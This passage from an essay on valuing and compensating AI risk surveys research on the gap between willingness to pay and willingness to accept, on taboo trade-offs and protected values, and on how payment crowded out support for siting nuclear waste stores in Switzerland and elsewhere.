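Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, tried to remove such misunderstandings. Their precautions included anonymous answers and a pricing method under which participants did best by stating their true values. The gap for mugs then disappeared. In a reply to critics (2011), Plott and Zeiler say that such procedures can make the gap for consumer goods appear or disappear.

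Attempts to replicate the result have been mixed. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap: A failed replication of Plott and Zeiler*, could not reproduce it. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden, in a reassessment that reuses Plott and Zeiler's title, did find that the gap disappeared for mugs. But they also pointed to data that Plott and Zeiler had collected and left out of the 2005 paper, which showed a large and persistent gap for lotteries under the same careful procedures. New experiments confirmed the lottery gap.

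An AI risk is much more like a lottery than a mug, so better instructions probably wouldn't close the gap, though they might shrink it. People who answer one unfamiliar question about AI compensation in an online survey have had no practice, and may well answer as if they were starting a negotiation.

### Caution and responsibility

A person may understand the question and still not know what the good is worth to her. Chapman and colleagues favour explanations that allow for this, including a theory called Cautious Utility. Suppose she thinks a lottery ticket is worth between $3 and $8. If she is cautious, she won't pay more than $3, in case it is worth no more than that, and she won't sell for less than $8. The gap then measures how unsure she is, and it can arise even if she doesn't dislike losses.

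For AI, the range could be very wide. Suppose a bystander takes a rating of "low" to mean that her own chance of dying is between one in a million and one in a thousand. At $10 million per expected death, she would value the risk at between $10 and $10,000. If she were cautious, she would pay at most $10 to remove it and demand at least $10,000 to accept it, a ratio of 1,000. If this explanation is right, developers could narrow the gap by publishing a range of probabilities that outsiders trusted, though nobody seems to have tested that for AI.

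This kind of caution is sensible when a decision is hard to reverse and better information may arrive soon. But it favours whatever situation people are already in, so the same person might refuse to pay to remove a risk that she would never have agreed to take on.

People may also dislike being responsible for harm. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm that people cause more harshly than equal harm that they fail to prevent. The water survey contains a suggestive comparison. Some respondents could accept less thorough water treatment in exchange for a lower bill, while others could pay to prevent an outside source, such as upstream pollution, from raising the risk. Both groups chose between the same two levels of risk, 50 and 70 per 1,000, but the first valued a 1-in-1,000 change at $57.10 and the second at $12.52.

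We would expect this if people are more reluctant to take money for creating a danger than to leave an existing one alone. Viscusi and Huber did not design the survey to test this, and responsibility doesn't explain all of the results. Respondents who chose between safer water and a lower bill weren't adding to anybody's risk, but they still valued safer water more highly than those who paid for it.

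Someone who accepts money for an AI risk is agreeing to a danger that her children and neighbours will share. If she is reluctant for that reason, it is hard to call her reluctance a mistake. But if each person's price includes compensation for the danger to everyone else, an analyst who adds up the prices counts the same danger many times.

### Which measure should a government use?

Jack Knetsch has long argued that losses should be valued by WTA, the sum that would leave people no worse off after a policy takes something from them, rather than by what they could afford to pay to prevent the loss. Knetsch, Riyanto and Zong (2012), in *Gain and Loss Domains and the Choice of Welfare Measure*, warn that almost all current practice uses the wrong measure and can therefore give seriously biased advice. They suggest that controlling air pollution in Los Angeles may have looked like a poor bargain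 for this reason. Cleaning up the air reverses a loss if clean air is the starting point, although it would otherwise seem to be a gain, for which WTP is the natural measure.

Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, doubts that a choice of measure can settle such cases. He points out that the test of whether winners could compensate losers has two parts, which may give different results. In the earlier example, 100,000 people exposed to a small added risk would demand $51 million to accept it but could offer only $10 million to stop the project. Suppose the project's backers would pay $30 million to go ahead and would want $45 million to give it up. The project fails one part of the test because the backers would not pay enough to compensate the public, but passes the other because the public could not offer enough for the backers to give it up.

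The gap makes this conflict more likely, but Hammitt notes that the conflict existed already. When the same people receive the benefits and bear the costs, he argues, they either want the policy or they don't, whichever way round an analyst puts the question. When benefits and costs fall on different people, he thinks it more useful to ask openly whether the gains to some justify the harm to others than to hide that question in a technical debate about measures.

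WTP is therefore a reasonable stand-in when an office is deciding how much of its own money to spend on safer software, since its staff get the protection and bear the expense, but it is much harder to defend when a hospital patient is exposed to attacks by a system she has never used.

Viscusi (2015), in *Reference-Dependence Effects in Benefit Assessment*, puts the burden of proof on those who want to depart from WTP. He asks for evidence from the kind of risk in question and an assessment of whether the cause of the gap is rational. Labour-market figures for the value of a statistical life show no significant gap, so he sees no case for adjusting them. The water survey does show a gap, but if much of it arises because people are careless with savings on a bill, a government has little reason to build that carelessness into its safety rules.

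His demand for evidence is sound, but regulators have no firm evidence to use for AI. Nobody has established that WTP and WTA agree for an imposed catastrophic risk, and the labour-market data cover workers who chose their jobs. A government that actually means to compensate people also can't require their valuations to be rational. If they value its cheques at less than face value, they will turn down a sum that an economist considers generous.

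### Is the public entitled to a world without the added risk?

Using WTA assumes that the public has this right, while using WTP assumes that the developer has a right to release the system.

The argument for treating the public as entitled to its current level of safety is that the developer is proposing the change. Nobody would ask a homeowner how much she would pay her neighbour not to store explosives in his garage. But a strict right to be free of any added risk would rule out much of ordinary life. Every new driver slightly increases the danger to pedestrians without compensating them. Blocking an AI system can also take something away. A patient who might have been saved by an AI-discovered drug could say that she is the one facing a loss, and ask how much compensation she would need to give up that chance.

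Developers can also argue that if one company held back, most of the added risk would arrive anyway because its rivals would release similar systems. If so, the public is in the position of the water customers who could pay to stop a rise in risk that was already on its way, and those customers gave one of the lowest values in the survey. The argument has some force for a single company but none for the industry as a whole, because the companies together create the risk that each describes as inevitable.

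The passage of time also favours developers, because people may come to regard the risk as normal after living with powerful AI systems for a few years. In the example above, an analyst who then measured their willingness to pay to remove the risk would get $10 million, although the same people would have demanded $51 million to accept it before the release. Knetsch's approach avoids this only if the analyst keeps the earlier, safer world as the reference point.

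For large risks, it matters who holds the right, even to the perfectly consistent woman at the start of this section. If she has a right to be free of a 1-in-7 risk of death, no developer can pay her enough to accept that risk. If the developer has a right to impose it, she would pay at most 46% of everything she consumes to prevent it.

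## Why do some people refuse to trade safety at any price?

A consistent person may refuse a very large risk at any price, but that can't be why roughly seven in ten of the Greensboro shoppers refused a tiny added risk from a household product. Many of them had probably driven to the shop, accepting a small risk of death to save time. Psychologists explain such refusals differently, suggesting that some people think the exchange itself is wrong.

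### When a price is an insult

Fiske and Tetlock argue in *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997) that people organise their dealings in four basic ways. Under communal sharing, as in most families, members give and take without keeping accounts. Under authority ranking, as in an army, rank determines who gets what. Under equality matching, people take turns and return favours, and under market pricing they buy and sell.

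Trade-offs within one of these arrangements may be painful, but they make sense to the people involved. People take offence when someone applies the rules of one arrangement to a matter that belongs to another. Suppose five people share the driving to work, and the newest member proposes to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth because she owns a Mercedes. Working out that trade is no harder than choosing a car, but the others would probably find her rude because members of a car pool take equal turns. People usually react most strongly when someone introduces a price into communal sharing. Fiske and Tetlock imagine a mother who offers to nurse her sick child for $30 an hour, payable with interest when the child turns 21.

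Fiske and Tetlock describe a taboo trade-off as a comparison or transaction that violates deep beliefs about relationships such as that between parent and child. A parent who names a price for her child shows everyone, herself included, that she doesn't understand what being a parent means. Fiske and Tetlock sum this up as "to compare is to destroy". The difficulty of comparing unlike things is only part of the problem, since people feel no shame when they compare unlike things in a shop.

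Protection from harm is partly a communal matter. Everyone in a country shares its police and army, and Fiske and Tetlock observe that most Americans take for granted some duty to protect others from harm. On this theory, the same person could accept danger money from an employer, because a job is already a market relationship, but be insulted by a cheque from an AI company for an equal danger. She wouldn't necessarily be insulted, because people judge new situations by analogy with familiar ones, and she might see the cheque as a wage, a bribe or her share of the nation's wealth.

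### The hospital administrator

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, tested how people react to taboo trade-offs. They define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental importance, which rules out weighing it against ordinary goods. This definition describes what people profess, and they acknowledge that people's actual choices may not live up to it.

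In their first experiment, students from campus political groups judged deals that Americans can legally make, such as buying a house or paying a doctor, and deals that they mostly can't, such as buying votes, body organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for the forbidden deals and 2.68 for the legal ones. The libertarians (only 12 students) barely objected to any of the deals, while socialists disliked even some of the legal ones. What people consider sacred evidently depends on their community.

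The second experiment concerned Robert, who runs health care at a large hospital. For half of the 228 participants, he had to choose between spending $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old who would die without it, and spending the money on better equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. For the other half, he had one liver and had to choose which of two equally sick boys would get it, which is a tragic trade-off, a choice between two sacred values. Robert decided either quickly and easily or after long and difficult thought, and participants then rated his decision.

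| Average outrage at Robert (1 to 7) | He saves Johnny | He chooses the alternative | He decides quickly | He decides slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life or $1 million (taboo) | 2.45 | 5.41 | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny's life or another boy's (tragic) | 3.72 | 3.81 | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants condemned Robert most (5.71) when he thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital, and least (1.51) when he immediately chose to save Johnny. They were more than twice as outraged when he saved Johnny after long thought as when he saved him immediately. When he had to choose between two children, they thought better of him if he took a long time to decide, whichever child he saved.

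People who had read about the money also became somewhat more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing and suggest that just thinking about a taboo trade-off makes people feel tainted. They also offer a more mundane explanation, that the story convinced readers that hospitals need more organs.

The two kinds of choice are less distinct than the ratings suggest. Better equipment and doctors save lives too, so if Robert had described the $1 million as the price of treating ten other children, the decision would have looked tragic. In *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003), Tetlock reports that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off often go along with it once somebody presents it as routine or tragic.

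Tetlock and colleagues did not ask about AI companies. If these reactions carry over to AI, people will condemn a developer that openly weighs expected deaths against revenue, as they condemned Robert, and a longer and more careful analysis will make their judgment harsher. A developer that weighs deaths from releasing a system against deaths from delaying a medicine should get credit for taking its time, but it can honestly make that comparison only if the medicine is likely to exist. These reactions would also create a troubling incentive to hide the trade-off. Fiske and Tetlock describe how officials who have to make taboo trade-offs avoid blame by obscuring them, delaying them or passing them to somebody else. Explaining the trade-off plainly is probably the least effective way to avoid blame, though the public would need that explanation to judge the decision.

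### Rules about actions

The psychologist Jonathan Baron uses the term "protected values" for much the same thing. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) propose that these values come from rules about what a person may do, and that people who hold them care about whether they take part in a transaction as well as about its results.

People who hold a protected value tend to be insensitive to quantity. If their rule forbids an act, the amount of damage hardly matters to them. For example, people who hold a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, reproduced this insensitivity with one of two methods of asking but not the other, so it may partly reflect how researchers ask the question.

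The rule also binds the person who holds it more than it binds others. Someone with a protected value for forests will say that she shouldn't buy shares in a logging company even if her purchase changes nothing and somebody else will buy them if she doesn't. Similarly, a person might turn down $1,000 for accepting an AI system that its developer will release regardless. On Baron and Spranca's account, she is refusing to take part in the release, and this makes sense even though it protects nobody.

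A rule against doing harm is stricter about acts than about omissions. In one test, respondents consider a vaccine that would save 1,000 children from an epidemic but would itself kill some children, and give the largest number of vaccine deaths at which they would still start the programme. Somebody who only counted deaths would answer 999. Most people give a much lower number, and Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with protected values showed this omission bias more strongly. Some were also more willing to sacrifice a value to prevent a loss than to make a gain. Releasing an AI system is an act and holding it back looks like an omission, so people who hold safety sacred may object to deaths caused by a release but tolerate a larger number caused by a delay.

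The evidence conflicts on whether protected values more often forbid action or require it. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) found that they were associated with a duty to act more often than with a ban on acting. Someone who feels a duty to protect people from disease could hold a protected value that favours releasing an AI system.

Finally, people with protected values tend to get angry at the thought of a trade-off and to deny that one is necessary. Baron and a colleague later asked 52 people to imagine being president and having to cut one of two programmes. Participants said that "choices like this can always be avoided" in 23% of cases when both programmes involved protected values, and in 12% when neither did.

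### How firm is a refusal?

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports seven experiments, including the presidential exercise, that tested whether people who refuse a trade-off can be persuaded to reconsider. The experiments mostly asked people to think harder about their refusal. Someone who says that no benefit could justify cutting down an ancient forest, for example, may not have considered a benefit as large as a cure for malaria.

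Challenging people to think of exceptions reduced their absolute refusals, but only partly. In one experiment, participants tried to imagine a benefit that would justify an act they had ruled out, such as causing the extinction of a fish species. Among those who did this for half of the items, the share of absolute refusals on those items fell from 48% to 34%. It stayed the same on the other items, so people apparently didn't look for exceptions unless asked. In another experiment, the challenge changed people's minds on 40% of the items for which they had found an exception, but they had found one for only about a third of the items.

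Lowering the probability of harm had a larger effect. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as a government official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a stomach ache in one in a million people who ate it to the extinction of several species, and the benefits ranged from higher profits for American farmers to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. They told participants to assume the probabilities came from the most objective source they could imagine. They recorded a protected value whenever someone said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or unacceptable even then.

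| Chance of the harm, with the benefit certain | Approval where the person had no protected value | Approval where the person had one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Participants rated each case before they answered the question about principle. When they later said any harm was unacceptable, they had still approved the wheat 43% of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was smallest. Absolute refusals made up 30% of answers when the benefit went to American farmers and consumers, but 19% when it went to countries short of grain or to malnourished children. The sample was small, young and mostly made up of students, but the task resembles an AI release more closely than most evidence on compensation does, because an official was imposing a new technology on people who hadn't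 asked for it.

Approving the wheat is inconsistent with treating the harm as infinitely bad. If a loss is infinite, then a benefit *B* that comes with any chance *p* of that loss has the expected value

*B* − *p* × ∞ = −∞

however small *p* is. A person who really valued life this way could never cross a street to collect a cheque for $1,000. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues note that refusers act as if a value had infinite utility, and they doubt that the idea is even coherent. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". They suggest that researchers measure trade-offs at small probabilities, where people will make them, and extrapolate to larger ones.

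The extrapolation is risky because people may treat a 1-in-10-million chance as zero, as Baron and Leshner recognise. If so, their approval doesn't show a rate at which they trade safety for benefits. They may also be judging a single decision, whereas a policy repeats the risk. A developer that took a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing a harm with each of 1,000 releases would have a 63% chance of causing it at least once. Someone might therefore approve a single release and reject the policy without contradicting herself.

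People can also react differently to the same facts when the description changes. McGraw and Tetlock (2005), in *Taboo trade-offs, relational framing, and the acceptability of exchanges*, showed participants exchanges between people in different relationships. In one story, many participants said that a man should not sell a pen at any price when the offer conflicted with the relationship behind it. In another, people preferred a request that disguised the market price to one that stated it openly.

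In a study involving President Clinton, describing a questionable exchange as a return of favours did not soften the reaction of people who already disliked him. An AI company that the public distrusts could have the same difficulty if it called its payments a "dividend".

In *The Price of Friendship*, a commentary on these studies, Johar (2005) doubts that people would be so strict outside a questionnaire. Participants who read the story about John were asked what he should do, which invited them to answer as moral philosophers. In everyday life, people regularly sell objects of sentimental value on eBay.

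### Does an exception prove insincerity?

Baron and Leshner accept that some refusals are bargaining ploys, but they think others are honest, even though people abandon them when questioned further. They also don't treat hypocrisy as proof that a person lacks the value she claims. Someone who buys a product that harms an endangered species may feel guilty about it, and her guilt is evidence that she holds the value.

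Promises work in a similar way. Someone who promises to meet a friend but stops to save a drowning child was not lying when she made the promise, and nobody would infer that she would also break it for $50. In the experiment on extinct fish and similar cases, the exceptions people found were mostly of this sort. They would sacrifice lives to save more lives, or one species to save several. Only about a quarter of the exceptions involved a different kind of good. Earlier questions in the survey may have prompted people to think of like-for-like trades, but a person who makes such a trade hasn't agreed to sell lives for money.

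A new description can also change what a person is agreeing to. *Against extensionality* argues that some framing effects are rational, contrary to the textbook view that reacting differently to two descriptions of the same thing is always an error. Accepting money as a bribe is a different act from accepting it as an apology, even if the sum is the same. But Tanner and Medin found that framing had no effect on people who held protected values strongly, though it strongly affected people with few such values.

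The experiments suggest that a refusal on a first questionnaire is often a rule the person hasn't tested against hard cases, and that some people relax the rule when they face such cases. The experiments don't show that people who refuse would really trade safety if offered enough.

### Four ways to mean no

People who refuse at any price are also hard to count, because people say no to a compensation question for several unrelated reasons. Suppose a survey offers up to $10,000 for accepting a 1-in-a-million risk from a new AI system.

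Survey respondents who tick the same box to refuse a trade can have different reasons. One holds a sacred value and thinks taking money for endangering others is wrong. Another gives a protest response, either because they might accept the risk but won't take a company's money, or because they think a parliament should decide the matter and resent the survey. A third believes the true risk is nearer 1 in 100 and is refusing that risk instead of the one in the question. A fourth ticks the box but would settle for $50,000.

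| What the "no" means | A question that would bring it out | The telling answer |
|---|---|---|
| Price above the range offered | Is there any sum you would accept? If so, how much? | The person names a sum |
| Disbelief | How large do you think the risk really is? Would you accept if somebody you trust confirmed the stated figure? | A higher estimate, then yes |
| Protest | Would you accept the same sum from another payer, or after a public vote? | Yes |
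| Sacred value | Is it wrong to take any sum for this? Would it be acceptable if it saved more lives than it cost? | Wrong for any sum, though perhaps acceptable for lives |

According to Baron and Leshner, researchers usually deal with protest responses by replacing an open question about value with a yes-or-no question about a particular amount. More people answer, but a "no" is even less informative. Baron and Leshner instead offered reasons to choose from, which worked better. When participants could only call an act acceptable or never acceptable, they chose "never" in 57% of cases. A different group, with ten options and a slightly different list of acts, said in 38% of cases that they could imagine no situation in which the act was acceptable, and in another 28% that it was unacceptable as a rule but with exceptions. Some of the apparent absolutism probably came from the lack of other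 options.

Doubts about safety are hard to remove. Even when told to assume the most objective source imaginable, respondents to the wheat survey agreed in 16% of cases that the wheat would be acceptable if its safety were certain, but that nobody could ever be certain. In a quarter of cases they worried about a slippery slope. Both worries seem likely to be stronger for AI, because developers admit that their tests miss things and that a more capable system may follow within months.

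The order of the questions also matters. In Baron and Leshner's last experiment, people approved harmful policies 36% of the time if they rated specific cases before answering general questions about their principles, and 18% of the time if they answered the general questions first. A survey firm could therefore change the number of refusers just by reordering its questions. Researchers can at least randomize the order and report the results for both.

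People who refuse for different reasons need different responses. More money may persuade someone whose price is $50,000, and an independent assessor may persuade a sceptic. A protester might want a different payer or a vote. None of these will persuade someone who thinks it is wrong to be paid at all.

### One hundred people, fifteen refusers

Even a few people who would truly refuse any payment can make it impossible to compensate everyone for a risk. Suppose 100 people face an added risk. Sixty would accept it for $100 and 25 for $1,000, but 15 would not accept it for any amount.

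The median demand, the middle one when all are ranked from lowest to highest, is $100. If the developer offered everyone that amount, 60 people would accept and 40 would think themselves wronged. The median would still be $100 if those 40 refused any sum, so it doesn't measure how strongly they object. At $1,000 each, 85 people would accept, but no amount would get all 100 to agree.

The mean doesn't exist, because the total includes 15 demands that no number can express. Baron and Leshner point out that a single such answer is enough to swamp everyone else's. An analyst who wants an average has to do something about the refusers, and the result depends almost entirely on what that is:

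| Treatment of the 15 refusers | Average demand |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | ($6,000 + $25,000) ÷ 85 ≈ $365 |
| Count each as $10,000 | $1,810 |
| Count each as $1 million | $150,310 |
| Take them at their word | No finite average |

Leaving out refusers, as the insecticide study did, produces a figure of $365 that ignores the people who object most. Taking every refusal literally doesn't work either, because any project that affected even one refuser would fail a cost-benefit test, whatever its benefits. If someone else found withholding a life-saving medicine equally unthinkable, releasing the system and blocking it would both have an infinite cost, and the test would give no answer.

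Much of this disappears if the analyst asks what people would pay to avoid the risk (willingness to pay) instead of what compensation they would require to bear it (willingness to accept). A refuser can't pay more than she has, so someone whom no sum would compensate might now count for a few hundred dollars, much like her neighbours. The choice of measure therefore matters far more for refusers than for anyone else, because willingness to accept gives them a veto.

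Requiring unanimous agreement also gives a veto to people who refuse at any price, even if they are rare. If only one person in 1,000 were like this, the chance that a town of 10,000 people had none of them would be about 1 in 22,000. Most AI risks fall on far more than 10,000 people.

### Is it reasonable to refuse?

Baron objects that a society can't honour absolute refusals, because it has a limited amount to spend and can't devote it all to human life, forests or any other single good. In *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (1997), Baron argues that measuring people's values can lead to more efficient decisions about health care and the regulation of risk. If people won't say how much safety is worth to them, officials will still make the trade-off, but with less information.

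Avoiding thoughts of money also costs individuals money. In *The price of not putting a price on love*, McGraw, Davis and colleagues found that people planning weddings and funerals chose more expensive goods over equally appealing cheaper ones, searched less for low prices and were less willing to haggle when the purchase symbolised love.

The psychologist Steven Sloman worries more about politics. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, he argues that sacred values attract people partly because they let them skip the hardest step in a decision, weighing one good against another, and still feel principled. He cites research by the political scientist Timothy Ryan, which found that people who saw the funding of American state pensions in moral terms resisted compromise more and wanted to punish politicians who compromised. In another study, students who read absolutist arguments were more likely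 to call an issue too important for ordinary democratic politics, though their opinions on it didn't change.

Sloman admits to the same failing. He wants governments to require electric cars and would rather not put the matter to a vote. He also concedes that a good citizen needs some sacred values, such as not harming others. That concession is awkward here, because a person who refuses payment to let an AI company endanger her neighbours is acting on that same value.

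The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defends people who refuse such trades in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). In a passage that Baron and Leshner quote, she objects that cost-benefit analysis does not account for goods that people value as unique and irreplaceable, or for the norms that forbid certain trades in them. In her view, asking what an endangered species is worth in dollars already leaves out part of how people value it. Joseph Raz, whom Fiske and Tetlock quote, makes a related point about friendship and marriage. He thinks that weighing a friendship against a higher standard of living is itself a loss, because a person who can make that comparison is less capable of being a friend.

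Raz's argument works best for relationships, where a person's attitude is part of what makes the relationship valuable. It applies less well to safety. Pricing a bridge's repairs doesn't make the bridge less safe, and an engineer who refuses to compare costs may leave a worse bridge unrepaired. But paying people to accept danger can change their relationship with whoever creates the risk. A developer owes the people it exposes to risk an effort to keep them safe, and once it has paid them, it may feel that it has bought the right to stop trying. A parent who refuses to sign away that duty on a child's behalf therefore has a reason beyond unwillingness to weigh trade-offs.

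Even Baron's own approach allows a defence of refusal. Philosophers who judge acts by their consequences have long argued that people should sometimes follow a rule without exceptions, because they can't reliably recognise the exceptions when they arise. Baron and Leshner's example is terrorism, whose perpetrators usually believe that they serve a greater good and are almost always wrong. Few participants gave this argument as their reason, but it applies quite well to a developer that would profit from deciding that its own system is an exception.

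These arguments give little support to people who also refuse to weigh lives against other lives. If an AI system would prevent 1,000 deaths from disease and cause 10 in accidents, rejecting it would result in 990 more deaths, and anyone who rejects it owes the families of those people an explanation. Refusing to accept money in exchange for the 10 deaths requires no such explanation.

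## Does offering compensation win acceptance?

A developer that offers money may win over people whose price it meets and fail to persuade those who refuse every sum, but it may also lose people who would have accepted the risk without payment. In a well-known Swiss survey about nuclear waste, support halved once the researchers mentioned payment.

### Half, then a quarter

In 1970 Richard Titmuss claimed that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty and makes them less willing to give. Most economists assumed instead that payment would add to donors' existing generosity. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, tested the claim on a harder case, a nuclear waste storage site.

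In spring 1993, researchers surveyed 305 people in the Swiss region where a nuclear waste store might be built. Later that year the developer chose a site at Wellenberg, in the municipality of Wolfenschiessen, and residents voted on it in 1994. In the survey, 50.8% of respondents said they would permit the store in their own community, 44.9% said they would not, and 4.3% did not care where it went.

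The researchers then repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident of the host community. The stated payment was 2,500 Swiss francs (CHF) per person per year for 117 respondents, CHF 5,000 for 102, and CHF 7,500 for 86. Median household income in the survey was CHF 5,250 a month, so a couple offered the top amount would have received almost three months' extra income every year.

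Support fell to 24.6%, and the size of the payment made no significant difference. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the research, reports a smaller drop in support among another sample of 206 residents, from 41.0% to 27.4%.

The design may have exaggerated the fall. The same 305 people answered both questions, and someone who has just agreed to take the waste out of public spirit may feel that an offer of money devalues her answer. People asked only the paid question might have reacted less strongly to the money. The groups were also too small to measure the effect of the amount well. A difference in support of less than about 12 percentage points between the lowest and highest payments would not have been statistically significant.

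### Duty, danger or bribery

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's explanation is crowding out, a fall in willingness to cooperate caused by the offer of payment. Suppose a resident accepts the store when

sense of duty + payment > cost of living near it

with all three measured in francs per year. If she puts the cost at CHF 4,000 and her duty at CHF 5,000, she accepts without payment. Now an offer of CHF 2,500 makes the matter feel like a business deal, and her sense of duty shrinks to CHF 1,000. The left side comes to CHF 3,500 and she refuses. An offer of CHF 7,500 would bring it to CHF 8,500, and she would accept again.

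On this account, a small payment can be worse than none, but a large enough one should still work. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found roughly this pattern in laboratory tasks, where paid participants did as well as unpaid ones only when the pay was considerable. In the Swiss survey, acceptance did not recover even though the sums offered were high.

Residents might also have taken the offer of thousands of francs a year per family as a sign that the government knew of some undisclosed danger in the waste. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee considered this explanation and rejected it in favour of crowding out. Schnedler and Vanberg (2014) cite a review in which theories of this type fitted only about a third of the economic experiments on crowding out. They add that payment can hardly reveal a hidden danger in tasks as simple as sorting papers. It could more plausibly do so for a nuclear store or for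 a new AI model, whose developer knows far more about it than the public does.

Or residents may have seen the money as a bribe. Someone can keep her sense of duty and believe the official risk figures, but still refuse because accepting would now look like selling her neighbours' safety. This would explain better than crowding out why the amount offered had little effect, since people who object to a bribe would also object to a larger one. It also fits the outrage people feel at taboo trade-offs.

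Withdrawing an offer of compensation may not restore support. When an Israeli day-care centre began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centre dropped the fine. The usual interpretation of Gneezy and Rustichini's finding is that the fine had turned an obligation to the teachers into a service parents could buy.

### How the Swiss actually voted

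The real offer was mostly to the community instead of to individuals. According to Année Politique Suisse's *Autorisation d'un dépôt pour déchets faiblement et moyennement radioactifs*, Wolfenschiessen would receive CHF 3.5 million a year for 40 years. The electricity company of the surrounding canton, Nidwalden, would get free power worth about the same. Wolfenschiessen had about 2,000 inhabitants, so its share was about CHF 1,750 per person per year, not far below the smallest sum in the survey.

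The town's voters approved the agreement in mid-1994. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*, a paper from the national waste cooperative, reports that 63% voted to host the company that would build and run the repository, and 70% voted for the necessary change to local zoning.

This is far above 24.6%, and a substantial payment evidently didn't prevent a majority in favour. The result doesn't disprove crowding out, because nobody knows how the town would have voted without the money, and people who turn out for a referendum differ from people who answer a survey. Residents may find it easier to accept money their own council negotiated for the town budget than a cheque in their own name.

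In June 1995, 52.5% of the canton's voters rejected the store anyway. They had a vote on the project because the canton had adopted a constitutional initiative in 1990, according to Nagra, the waste cooperative. The developer later proposed only a test gallery, which it expected to be easier to accept. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 57.5% voted against the gallery, while the host community, which stood to gain financially, was again in favour.

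The free electricity was worth about CHF 100 per person when spread over the canton's roughly 35,000 people. The people with the most to gain said yes even though they lived closest to the waste, while those with little to gain said no. This fits ordinary economics, though the developer may also have spent more time winning the town's trust. With AI, most of the public would be in the canton's position, because the risk reaches everyone and a payment shared among everyone would give each person little.

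### Landfills and prisons, but not nuclear waste

Compensation has a better record with less frightening facilities. Kunreuther and Easterling (1996) reviewed the evidence in *The Role of Compensation in Siting Hazardous Facilities* and concluded that compensation can win acceptance for landfills and prisons. They found that it has serious limits where the public regards a facility as particularly risky or doubts its legitimacy, as with nuclear waste.

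Massachusetts offered a dollar per ton of waste to a town that would host a plant for recovering materials and energy from rubbish. Haverhill agreed, then withdrew when residents objected. North Andover accepted the plant in 1977 after a town meeting approved it almost unanimously. The state offered both towns the same payment, so something besides the money must have affected their decisions.

In American studies of nuclear waste siting, offering money usually makes little difference to acceptance. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and a national sample of 1,201 people for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990). Offering annual payments did not significantly reduce opposition to a local repository. Nevadans' willingness to accept one depended on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and whether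 they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the site safely.

That is a failure to persuade, which is milder than the Swiss reversal. A Pennsylvania study by Oberholzer-Gee and Kunreuther came closer to a reversal. It asked 509 township supervisors how they would vote on a radioactive waste site and how they would react if the cash payments tripled. Tripling the payments reduced the supervisors' support by 11 percentage points, but only after the analysis controlled for the extra public support they expected the money to bring. Winning public support is the main purpose of such payments, so the figure doesn't show that tripling them would backfire overall.

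### Towns that agreed to take nuclear waste

Some communities have accepted even nuclear waste. In Finland, the council of Eurajoki approved a repository for spent fuel in 2000. Finnish law gave the council a veto, and the town already hosted two reactors. The developer had agreed to lease a local manor house and to help finance a new home for the elderly.

Sweden let two towns with nuclear plants, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, compete to host its nuclear waste repository. A 2009 agreement, reached before the site was chosen, promised the losing town about three-quarters of a development package worth up to 2 billion kronor. Economists would expect the larger share to go to the town that took the waste, but promising it to the other town made the money hard to mistake for a bribe. Östhammar won, and its council confirmed its consent in 2020.

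Canada invited communities to volunteer to host a nuclear waste repository and let them withdraw at any stage before a final agreement. In 2024 it chose a site in north-western Ontario, after the township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both said they were willing. Ignace had negotiated about C$170 million, to be paid over several decades.

Money was present in all these cases, so it is at least compatible with consent. They have several other things in common that were missing from the Swiss survey:

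- The community could say no. Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson proposed in 1986 that communities hold such a right as a form of property, as Resources' *Compensating the Losers* describes. A payment offered to somebody who can refuse is a proposal. The same payment attached to a decision already taken can look like hush money.
- Residents or their officials could check on safety. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested strict federal standards and local control over a repository's operation for Nevada. In Providence, Rhode Island, a company that treated electroplating waste let citizens and city officials inspect its plant every year.
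- Part of the benefit was in kind and sometimes related to the harm. The Providence company also supplied fire-fighting equipment, which reduces the danger as well as compensating for it.
- People already accepted that the facility was needed. Spent fuel exists, and it has to go somewhere whether or not anyone builds another reactor.

These features weren't randomly assigned to towns and usually occurred together, so we can't tell from these cases which mattered most. The Nordic towns also had decades of experience with nuclear power and many residents who worked in the industry. None of these features guarantees acceptance, since Nidwalden's voters had the right to refuse and did so twice.

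### When money makes people angrier

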